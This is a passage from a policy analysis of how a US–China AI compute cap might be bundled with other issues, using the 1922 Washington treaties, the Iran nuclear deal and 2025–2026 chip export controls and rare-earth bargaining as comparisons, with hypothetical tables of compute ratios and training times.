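The Four-Power Treaty, signed in December 1921, replaced the alliance between Britain and Japan. The United States disliked that alliance because Japan was its most likely enemy in the Pacific. Under the new treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect one another's Pacific islands and to consult if a dispute arose, but they had no duty to fight for one another. Japan lost its only great-power ally, though Hall notes that the alliance already exempted Britain from joining a war against the United States. Kato told Hughes that the new treaty would help him accept the ratio.

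In the Nine-Power Treaty, the eight countries at the conference with interests in China promised to respect its independence and territory and not to seek special rights there. Japan gave up the most, because it had the most ambitious plans for China. Japan also returned the former German territory in Shantung to China under a separate agreement. But the promises were weak, because *Treaty between the United States of America, Belgium, the British Empire, China* (1922) entitled a country that suspected a violation only to "full and frank communication" with the others.

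| Commitment | What Japan gained | What Japan gave up | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship ratio | An end to a race it could not afford | 70% of American tonnage | Two years' notice, taking effect at the end of 1936 at the earliest |
| Fortification clause | No new American or British bases close to home | New bases on its outlying islands | With the ratio, as part of the same treaty |
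| Four-Power Treaty | A promise to respect its islands | The British alliance | One year's notice after ten years |
| Nine-Power Treaty | The same restraint from its rivals in China | New special rights in China | No end date |

The last column matters for what happened later. The governments had negotiated these commitments as a package, and none would have accepted its own concessions without the others'. But the treaties were mostly separate in law, and no clause ended the naval limits if a country broke its promises on China.

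### Cruisers and the second bargain

The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not how many a country could build. Hughes had wanted fixed ratios for smaller warships too. Britain proposed abolishing submarines, and when that failed it refused any limit on the ships it would need to hunt them. Salmond reports Britain's argument that in the recent war it had needed 3,000 vessels to deal with German submarines, only nine or ten of which were near its coasts at a time. This was another substantive link, and because the conference couldn't settle the submarine question, it didn't limit the numbers of destroyers, submarines or cruisers.

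Designers then built the most powerful ships that would still count as cruisers. Hall says the heavy cruiser of the 1920s was almost entirely a product of the treaty's limits. Some Japanese cruisers reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more than the navy declared. By 1929 Britain and the United States were close to a cruiser race with each other.

At London in 1930 the three countries extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Hall describes the result for Japan as a ratio of 10:7, with parity in submarines, which was better than Japan had done at Washington. But the Japanese navy and nationalists opposed the London treaty far more fiercely than the Washington treaty. In 1922 Kato had silenced his own officers by arguing that Japan needed good relations with the United States and could not afford the arms race. He had also secured the fortification clause. The government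 of 1930 had no comparable foreign concession to offer, and instead won the navy's consent with more funding. The missing concession is only part of the explanation, because the economic depression made everything harder. Still, the case suggests that a state that accepts an unequal limit in exchange for a concession will expect another concession when the limit is extended.

### What happened when Japan broke the China treaty

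Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931. The following February Henry Stimson, by then the US secretary of state, published a letter to the chairman of the Senate's foreign relations committee, which is reproduced in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Consul General at Shanghai (Cunningham)*. Stimson called the Washington treaties "interrelated and interdependent". He wrote that the United States had given up its lead in battleships and left Guam and the Philippines without further fortification partly because of the promises about China. He was hinting that Washington might reconsider the other treaties if Japan ignored the one on China.

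Washington did not act on the hint, and the naval limits stayed in force for nearly five more years. When Japan was about to leave the naval treaty, Davis, the chief American delegate at the London talks, advised against punishing it for using a legal right. In *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, he wrote that Japan's illegal act was to violate the Nine-Power Treaty, but "we are not dealing with that aspect of the Pacific problem now." American officials could have treated one broken commitment as the end of the whole package, but they kept the part that still worked.

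Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. Its note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, says Japan wanted to end the ratio system and abolish or sharply limit "aggressive war vessels". Japan had asked the other countries to give notice jointly, but they had refused. Japan complained about the ratio itself, without mentioning China or fortifications.

In 1936 Britain proposed keeping Article XIX as a separate agreement, with a change that would let it modernise its defences at Hong Kong. Japan, which had walked out of the latest naval conference, apparently wanted to keep the clause too. Davis told his colleagues that the fortification clause was "merely a link in a chain" that Japan had already broken in three or four places. In its formal reply, the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*, the United States refused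 to keep one part of a bargain after the other parts had gone. The clause therefore lapsed, even though the same reply said the United States had no present intention of changing the fortifications.

Bundling did spread the damage in that case. A more serious problem was also that one part of the package undermined another. The concession on western Pacific bases made the naval limit possible, but it meant the American and British fleets could do little to uphold the Nine-Power Treaty's promises about China. Hall writes that Japan pursued its aggression from 1931 "secure behind her Treaty navy".

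But Kato could probably not have accepted 60% without the fortification clause, and Hughes would not discuss the clause outside a comprehensive agreement. Without a broad package, there would therefore probably have been no naval limit at all. The limit on capital ships lasted until the end of 1936 and ended because Japan had come to reject the ratio. The package did more to create and prolong the limit than to destroy it, partly because the negotiators had not made the limits legally dependent on the promises about China.

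The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* reads the history differently, as a warning against formal AI agreements. It argues that Britain and the United States had organised their navies around limits that Japan then abandoned. The argument has some merit, since Japan timed many new ships for completion in 1937. But Japan gave two years' notice, and its withdrawal ended the treaty for everyone. Hall also shows that until the mid-1930s Britain and the United States kept their cruisers, destroyers and submarines well below what the treaty allowed, mainly to save money and because they expected further cuts.

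### The nuclear limits on Iran

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China on 14 July 2015. Despite its name, the agreement covered little besides Iran's nuclear programme and the sanctions other countries had imposed because of it.

The central issue was enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In a thousand atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Removing 825 of the others leaves seven in 175, or 4%, which is suitable for power stations. Removing another 140 leaves seven in 35, or 20%. Removing only about 27 more brings the share to 90%, the usual level for a bomb. Producing low-enriched uranium is therefore most of the work of enriching to bomb level, so the negotiators limited how much of it Iran could keep as well as how far Iran could enrich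 it.

| | Before the deal | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich | 10 years |
| Level of enrichment | Up to 20%, until an interim deal in 2013 | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | Under way | None | 15 years |

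Iran also removed the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium, and filled it with concrete. The US government estimated that these steps lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium mines and mills for 25. If Iran objected to an inspection at an undeclared site, a dispute procedure had to settle the matter within 24 days.

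Iran had to carry out the main steps before it received most of the relief. In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that it had done so, and the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted their nuclear-related sanctions. The United States kept its sanctions over terrorism, human rights and missiles, so it could still penalise Iran for conduct outside the deal, but these sanctions also deterred many foreign banks from dealing with Iran. Iran complained, with some reason, that it was getting less trade than it had bargained for.

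### Why the negotiators left out missiles and regional conduct

The United States at first wanted to discuss missiles. In February 2014 its lead negotiator, Wendy Sherman, told senators that a final agreement would have to address missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon. Iran refused to bargain over what it called its conventional defences. It had few modern aircraft, and Iraq had attacked its cities with missiles in the 1980s. Sherman also argued that the missiles would matter much less if Iran had no nuclear warhead to put on them.

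By that argument, the Iranian case differed from the Russian one. Every cut in warheads makes missile defence matter more to Russia, whereas limiting Iran's nuclear programme made its missiles less dangerous than they would otherwise have been, at least while the limits lasted. Iran's missiles and nuclear programme were still linked in substance, but the other countries had less reason to insist on settling both together.

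The negotiators partly addressed missiles. The UN Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal called on Iran to refrain for eight years from work on ballistic missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons, and it kept restrictions on arms sales for five years. An earlier resolution had forbidden the missile work. Iran replied that its missiles weren't designed for nuclear weapons and kept testing them.

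Critics thought these omissions were fatal. They said Iran could spend the money from sanctions relief on missiles and on armed groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. If that was true, the deal made the issues it left out worse, which is a stronger objection than saying it failed to solve them. Critics also argued that the United States had used up its best leverage, because international sanctions would be hard to rebuild after trade resumed. They worried even more about the expiry dates, because Iran could wait ten or fifteen years and then lawfully build a much larger nuclear industry, with its missiles already in place.

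The deal's defenders answered that a wider agreement was unobtainable. Russia and China had supported sanctions over the nuclear programme but had little interest in using them to change Iran's policy in Syria, where Russia and Iran were on the same side. A regional settlement would also have had to include Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Iran would have wanted to discuss their weapons and allies. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had authorised talks on nuclear matters only. In April 2015 he suggested that talks on other subjects might follow if these went well, but in October he ruled out further negotiations with the United States. His refusal supports the defenders' view of what was possible in 2015, but it undermines the hope that a narrow deal would soon lead to a broader one.

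### Withdrawal and the return of UN sanctions

Iran generally kept to the limits while the United States remained in the deal. The IAEA reported two small excesses of heavy water in 2016, which Iran corrected. Its findings covered only the commitments in the deal and the sites that inspectors could see, so they could not rule out hidden activities. The agency later found uranium traces at several undeclared places, apparently from work done before the deal. But neither the IAEA nor the US government found a violation that explains why the United States left.

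The deal had weak support in Washington from the start. Barack Obama did not submit it as a treaty because he had no prospect of winning two-thirds of the Senate. In September 2015, 58 of the 100 senators voted to move ahead with a resolution against it, two short of the 60 needed. The next president could therefore leave by reimposing sanctions. Early in 2018, American and European diplomats tried to negotiate an addition covering missiles, inspections and the expiry dates, but they could not agree on the expiry dates.

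Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran deal on 8 May 2018, citing its expiry dates, Iran's missiles and Iran's behaviour in the region. Two weeks later his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed twelve demands for a new agreement. Among other things, Iran would have to stop all enrichment, stop spreading its missiles, end its support for Hezbollah and withdraw its forces from Syria. The United States had in effect replaced a narrow deal with a demand for a very broad one, backed by heavy sanctions.

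No such agreement followed. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year and then exceeded them in stages, reaching 60% enrichment in April 2021. The lack of a wider deal is some evidence that one was out of reach, but Iranian leaders also had other reasons to refuse. They had just watched the United States abandon an agreement that Iran was keeping, so they had little reason to trust it with a larger one. They could also hope for a different president after 2020. Joe Biden's administration tried to restore the old deal first and improve it later, but did neither.

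By June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany triggered the deal's "snapback" procedure, which let a participant report serious non-performance to the Security Council. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. The Europeans offered a delay if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but Iran did not satisfy them. The sanctions returned on 27 September. Iran, Russia and China denied that the move was lawful.

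The earlier resolutions had banned missile work outright, so that ban came back too. A dispute about uranium had therefore reconnected the missile and nuclear issues, which the negotiators had separated in 2015.

### The price of each design

A broad package has more ways to fail. Suppose a package has four parts, each with a 90% chance of lasting ten years, and the failure of any part ends them all. If the parts fail independently, the package has a 66% chance of lasting. A deal with just one of these parts would have a 90% chance, but if there is also a one-in-three chance that opponents will destroy it because of what it omits, its chance falls to 60%. These numbers are invented, and changing them slightly would reverse the result. Governments negotiating a compute cap would have to estimate how likely domestic opponents are to destroy a narrow deal over its omissions, and how likely the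 failure of one part of a broad package is to end the others.

The Washington negotiators reduced the first risk by making most of the commitments legally independent of one another. The battleship limit therefore survived Japan's invasion of Manchuria, but Japan also faced no penalty under the naval treaty for breaking the Nine-Power Treaty on China. The Iran deal's snapback of sanctions was much stronger than the Nine-Power Treaty's right to communicate, but it was designed to punish Iran. If the United States withdrew, Iran's only remedy under the provision was to reduce its own compliance.

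By the time Japan left in 1934 and the United States left in 2018, a large part of the political class in each country had come to see the original terms as unfair. Neither country left because the other side had broken the limits. Kato had foreseen this problem in 1921 and asked for something he could show his own people. Obama had nothing similar to show the senators who cared most about missiles, and he probably could not have got it from Iran.

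## Chip export controls and rare earths, 2022–2026

If the United States asked China to accept a lower compute cap, Chinese negotiators would need a concession to show at home, as Kato did in 1921. The obvious request would be chips. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, while China dominates the supply of rare earths and several other minerals that American factories need. The two governments have bargained over these restrictions since 2025, but never as part of a deal on a compute cap.

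### What the United States restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the chip export controls. Its October 2022 rules stopped most sales to China of the chips used to train large AI models and of the machines that make those chips. The rules also barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce the chips.

At first the rules covered only chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered China a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data more slowly. BIS dropped the data-exchange criterion a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20.

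The H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic per second as an H100 but reads its memory about a fifth faster. That made it poor for training, which depends mostly on arithmetic, but good for inference, which depends heavily on memory speed because a model has to reread its weights for each token it writes. BIS had set its limits mainly in terms of arithmetic, so it had restricted Chinese training much more than Chinese inference. In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need to make their own AI chips.

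### The H20 and H200 sales

In April 2025, during a tariff war, Donald Trump's administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. It reversed this decision in July. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the restriction had been a negotiating chip, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the reversal was part of a deal over Chinese magnets. The administration also restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May and lifted the restriction in July, after China agreed to approve more exports of rare earths.

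In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Critics objected that a payment would not reduce any danger the chip posed to national security. The deal also showed Beijing that Washington would relax at least some of its controls for money. But Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

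In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump went much further and said he would allow sales of the H200, which does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as the H20 and more than three times as much as the 2022 limit allowed. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the arrangement. BIS began to consider applications case by case in January 2026, and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The chips come from Taiwan, but Nvidia has to bring them through the United States and pay a 25% tariff before sending them on to China, probably because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

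In July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries under China's own import licences came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the American licences apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

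By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter.

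Beijing was trying to reduce China's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. It left 600,000 Nvidia chips in Hong Kong, so getting them was not its top priority. It may still want newer chips or chipmaking machines, which Washington has not offered. In the first worked example, state B valued export relief at +3. For China, that number would depend heavily on which goods the relief covered, and American negotiators could easily overestimate it.

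### Rented computing and third countries

The early controls applied to goods, so a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent one in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and use it over the internet.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule intended to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). It took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Morrison Foerster's legal guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to Chinese companies. The rule also covers operators that use chips they already have for this purpose. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days,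 until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Running at half speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations in a year. At that rate, training a model like DeepSeek-R1 would take about four months, but a run of 10^27 operations would take more than 80 years. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing one cluster among several buildings.

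The rule resembles the hardware thresholds in proposed compute caps, except that it limits only one side. BIS has had to decide when two sites count as one and which company is the real customer. Inspectors under a negotiated cap would face the same questions.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The Commerce Department cited a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips would end up in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). A deal between Washington and Beijing on export controls would therefore affect at least five other countries with their own data centre plans.

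The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to BIS. The Treasury also leads the trade talks with China, so Bessent may have wanted something to trade away later. But China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, as saying that officials in Beijing blamed divisions inside the administration. China might make concessions to remove a bargaining chip, but it would gain little from a deal with one part of a divided government if another part could undo it.

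### What China can withhold

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemical properties. They are fairly common in the ground, but separating them is difficult and polluting. China does about 90% of the separation and also makes most of the world's strongest permanent magnets, which are used in electric motors, guided weapons and the machines that move silicon wafers during chipmaking.

In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earth metals and for magnets containing them. Ganglani (2026) writes in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* that the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe.

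On 9 October 2025 China announced much wider controls, which added five more metals. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) notes that they also covered some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export some goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. China would have reviewed applications involving the most advanced chips, or AI with possible military uses, case by case. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

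China also banned exports of three other minerals, gallium, germanium and antimony, to the United States on 3 December 2024, the day after BIS announced its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory. China produces nearly all the world's newly refined gallium, which goes into some kinds of chips and into telecommunications equipment.

China's rare earth controls work faster than the American chip controls. A car factory that runs out of magnets stops within weeks, whereas a Chinese AI company that can't buy the best chips falls behind over years. But China's leverage probably weakens each time Beijing restricts exports, because the restrictions encourage other countries to pay for their own mines and refineries. The American controls have similarly encouraged China to develop its own chips.

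China's newest export controls concern AI itself. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that developers have already published would be exempt, and the ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. Public comment closed on 15 November, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately.

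This gives Beijing little leverage over American AI companies, which are ahead of their Chinese rivals and can freely use what those rivals have already published. It would matter more if China stopped publishing its best models, which the authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. The ministry also said the controls were meant to prevent misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. A country could sincerely have that safety concern and still find the controls useful in a negotiation.

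Chip controls are substantively linked to a compute cap because they affect how much computing China can have below any limit. Rare-earth licensing would hardly change the value of a cap, so tying it to one would be mostly tactical. Chinese negotiators might still do so, since they used rare earths to get relief from chip controls in 2025.

### The truce of October 2025

The immediate cause of the truce was another American rule. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company at least 50% owned by them. The Affiliates Rule, as it became known, brought thousands more firms under the controls. China announced its wider rare-earth controls ten days later, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff.

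After Trump and Xi reached a deal in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year and lowered some tariffs. China suspended its October controls and its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony. It also promised to buy American soybeans and to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, an opioid. But China kept the licensing system of April 2025, and the United States kept its main controls on chips and chipmaking machines.

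The truce was due to end in November 2026. On 23 September, after meeting the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, Bessent announced that it would run until 10 January 2027. The two had discussed whether they "could do a bigger deal", but ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Bessent did not commit to one. BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the same date, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026), and China extended the suspension of its October controls to that date too.

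Both sides still added restrictions that the truce did not cover. In August 2026 China tightened its export controls on drones and their components, opened a security review of imported printers and copiers, and penalised six American organisations. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) describes these steps as a response to a series of American restrictions on Chinese companies. The United States also complained that China was approving too few rare-earth exports. Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a plan for an AI dialogue, but afterwards the White House was still asking for rare-earth shipments to return to "appropriate levels", according to Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

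The rule on rented computing was a harder test. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). China could easily have retaliated by letting its suspension of the mineral ban expire on 27 November. Instead it extended the suspension by two months, to 27 January (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). So Beijing did not immediately tie minerals to chips, though the short extension left it free to do so in January. Trump and Xi had met in the meantime, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

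### Taiwan and the Netherlands

The United States could not deliver everything China might want, because TSMC makes processors in Taiwan and ASML makes lithography machines in the Netherlands. Washington controls many of these goods indirectly through its foreign direct product rule, which requires licences for foreign-made products if their manufacture relied on certain American technology. The November 2026 rule kept the provision's worldwide reach for advanced chips.

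The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. Since 2023 it has also required licences for the best machines of the previous generation, which Chinese chipmakers use as a substitute. It imposed these restrictions partly under American pressure and might relax them if the pressure stopped, but an American president could not promise this on its behalf. Japan also makes essential chipmaking equipment and has its own controls.

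A dispute over Nexperia in 2025 showed how quickly a third country can become involved. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple chips for cars and other products. The Affiliates Rule would have applied to it because its owner was on the American blacklist. The day after BIS issued the rule, the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, citing concerns about its management and the possible loss of technology. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries warned of shortages. Beijing began allowing exports again after the Busan summit, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

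Taiwan poses a harder problem. Any plan to register chips as they leave the factory would need its help, but China regards Taiwan as its own territory and would almost certainly refuse to sign a treaty with it. TSMC could report its sales through a technical body, or the United States could pass on the information, though the second option would make China rely on its rival for the count. The Washington negotiators of 1922 did not have this problem, because all the countries that owned the fortified islands took part in the talks.

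### How much compute each country has

The research group Epoch AI estimates that American companies and institutions have acquired about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78% of what became available in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 10%, a ratio of about seven to one, and the American share is still rising.

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its average chip has only a little over half the performance of the world average. A treaty's choice of unit would therefore matter a great deal. A limit on the number of chips would favour the United States, whose chips are better, while a limit on total operations per second would let China make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this would use more electricity.

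Epoch relies largely on customs records, which work well because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The records are probably less reliable for smuggled chips and for chips made in China. The share of compute that a country's companies own may also differ from the share they use, since Chinese companies rent compute abroad.

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports a further Epoch estimate that about 60 of the largest data centres have the capacity of 12 million H100s, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Only three are in China. These figures imply the equivalent of about 44 million H100s worldwide and about 4.4 million in China. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong do about as much arithmetic as the same number of H100s, so they would add roughly a seventh to China's stock.

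Global AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A chip shipment that arrives seven months late therefore provides about half the share of the world's compute that it would have provided on time.

### A common ceiling or a proportional cut

A hypothetical case with two states can illustrate how export controls would interact with a cap. State A has the equivalent of 800,000 H100s and state B has 100,000, which is close to the estimated ratio. State A controls the supply of chips, and state B cannot expand its stock unless A relaxes its controls.

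| Agreement | A's stock | B's stock if the controls stay | B's stock with export relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 8 | 1 | More than 1 |
| Each side gives up half | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Common ceiling of 4 | 4 | 1 | Up to 4 |
| Common ceiling of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both sides give up half, A keeps its 8:1 advantage, and export relief doesn't help B because B is already at its limit. B could fairly say that the agreement locks in its inferiority. Japan resented a battleship ratio of 5:3, which was much less unequal than 8:1.

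A common ceiling of 4 narrows the gap even if the controls stay. But B is then allowed three more units that it can't obtain, which gives it a strong reason to demand relief. Lowering the ceiling to 1 removes that reason, because B already has 1 unit and more chips would put it over the limit, though it would still need to replace chips that fail or become obsolete. A deeper cut under a common hardware ceiling therefore makes B less interested in export relief, whereas deeper warhead cuts made Russia more concerned about missile defence. But A would have to give up seven-eighths of its stock, and it's hard to imagine an American government agreeing to that while companies are still paying for the data centres.

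A would give up less under a cap on training runs, because it could keep its hardware and use it for inference. The next table assumes that all chips run at half speed and that each state trains one model a year at the limit and uses the rest of its capacity for inference. With export relief, B's stock rises from 1 to 4.

| Limit on one training run | Time A needs | Time B needs | Time B needs with relief | A's inference capacity relative to B's | The same with relief |
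|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 29 days | 231 days | 58 days | 20 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3 days | 23 days | 6 days | 8.5 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 hours | 2.3 days | 14 hours | 8 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Under a cap of 10^27, the controls matter for training because B needs its entire stock of chips for nearly eight months to train the largest permitted model, which leaves little for anything else. Under a cap of 10^25, B needs a little over two days, so the controls barely affect its largest model. They still limit how many copies of that model B can run. With eight times B's inference capacity, A can serve eight times as many customers or run eight times as many AI agents on software, research or intelligence work.

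A low limit on training runs thus removes only part of B's complaint. The controls would also still affect training indirectly, because A could do eight times as many permitted runs and test many more methods. Under a tight cap, better methods would be the main way to get ahead.

### Why each side might link the controls to a cap

A Chinese negotiator could argue that a cap under continuing export controls would leave China permanently behind. That is true of a proportional cut and partly true of a limit on training runs, which would leave the gap in inference untouched, but it is not true of a low common ceiling on hardware. The argument also depends on what would happen without an agreement. If the American share kept rising, as it did in early 2026, even a freeze at the present ratio would leave China better off than no agreement would. But if Beijing expects Chinese chips to catch up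 within a few years, accepting a freeze would mean giving up that chance.

An American negotiator could reply that the lead in compute makes a cap safe to sign. Suppose the limit is 10^25 and B secretly begins a run of 10^27. With a compute stock of 1, B needs 231 days. A needs 29 days, so it could discover the violation as late as day 202 and still finish a run of the same size first. If export relief had raised B's stock to 4, A would have to discover the violation by day 29.

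But B has to consider that A might break the agreement. A could then complete the forbidden run in 29 days, and B would finish 202 days later even if it started on the same day. Relief would cut that delay to 29 days. A's lead therefore makes the cap safe for A but dangerous for B, and both governments could be sincere and have substantive reasons for their positions. A common hardware ceiling of one unit would be better for both in this respect, since either would need 231 days to finish such a run, but A would have to give up the seven units that now provide its security.

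The times in the table hold only if no state hides chips and only compute matters. A state with better algorithms would need fewer operations, and a state that had concealed 100,000 extra chips would be faster than the table shows. Gan's model of a pause in AI development still supports the same conclusion, because the leader had less time to respond when the follower had as much compute.

Many Americans also want the lead for its own sake. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. Someone with this view would oppose easing export controls even if inspectors could prove that China was keeping to a cap, and would probably oppose a low common cap too.

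### Which controls the two governments traded

| Measure | Relief | What the other side gave | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licence requirement for the H20, April 2025 | Reversal in July 2025 | More magnets, according to US officials | China discouraged purchases |
| US Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Suspension from November 2025 | Suspension of China's October 2025 controls | Both sides extended to 10 January 2027 |
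| US ban on H200 sales | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 | No announced concession | China limited imports, and Nvidia stopped shipping |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, December 2024 | Suspension from November 2025 | Part of the wider truce | China extended to 27 January 2027 |
| China's rare-earth licensing, April 2025 | More licences, but no suspension | Reversals on the H20 and chip-design software | The US still wanted larger shipments in September 2026 |
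| US controls on chipmaking machines | None | – | The controls remain |

Most of the measures the United States and China traded away were new. Washington introduced the H20 requirement, the software restriction and the Affiliates Rule in 2025 and withdrew or suspended each within months. China's October controls lasted about three weeks before Xi agreed to suspend them. These trades mostly returned both countries to where they had been shortly before, so they are weak evidence that either would give up a control it had relied on for years.

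The H200 decision is the main exception, because it permitted sales that the United States had blocked since 2022. It does not look like a trade, because China announced nothing in return and Nvidia had lobbied for the change for months, although AsiaOne describes a licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing negotiated. The decision shows that an American president can relax an important chip control without a treaty or a vote in Congress. That would make relief easier to offer in return for a compute cap, but also easier for a later president to withdraw.

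Concessions differ in how easily a government can reverse them. BIS can restore a suspended rule in a day. It can also require a data centre abroad to stop renting chips to Chinese customers, although the operator might resist. The United States can't recall a chip that has reached China, but that chip matters less as the world's stock of chips grows. A lithography machine is the most lasting concession, because it can produce new chips for many years and Chinese engineers can learn from it. This may be why Washington has never traded its controls on chipmaking machines, even though Beijing would probably value access to those machines most.

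China has kept its options open just as carefully, suspending its controls without repealing them, first for a year and then for two months. Two months is long enough for a soybean purchase or a shipment of magnets, but a suspension that short would be a poor exchange for a cut in computing hardware, because a country that had dismantled a data centre would need far longer to rebuild it.

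## Military AI and cyber capabilities outside a training cap

The precision missiles that worried Moscow were mostly outside the warhead limits, and each cut in warheads would have made the missiles more dangerous. A cap on AI training would also leave out many military uses of AI and most hacking. A government would have good grounds to hold up a lower cap only over those that become more valuable as the cap falls.

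### What armed forces could still do

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is a good test because it has detailed rules and bans all training above 10^24 FLOP. It binds governments as well as companies. It names exceptions, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, but none for military use. Either the United States or China could veto new exceptions.

| Military activity | Training compute | Under the draft |
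|---|---|---|
| Training a new general model for intelligence and planning | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Adapting a model that predates the agreement | Up to 10^23 FLOP | Allowed, but US and Chinese inspectors must approve runs above 10^22 |
| Training a small model to recognise vehicles from a drone | About 3 × 10^18 FLOP | Allowed without notice |
| Running existing models | None | Allowed, but only in declared data centres if the site has more than 16 H100s |

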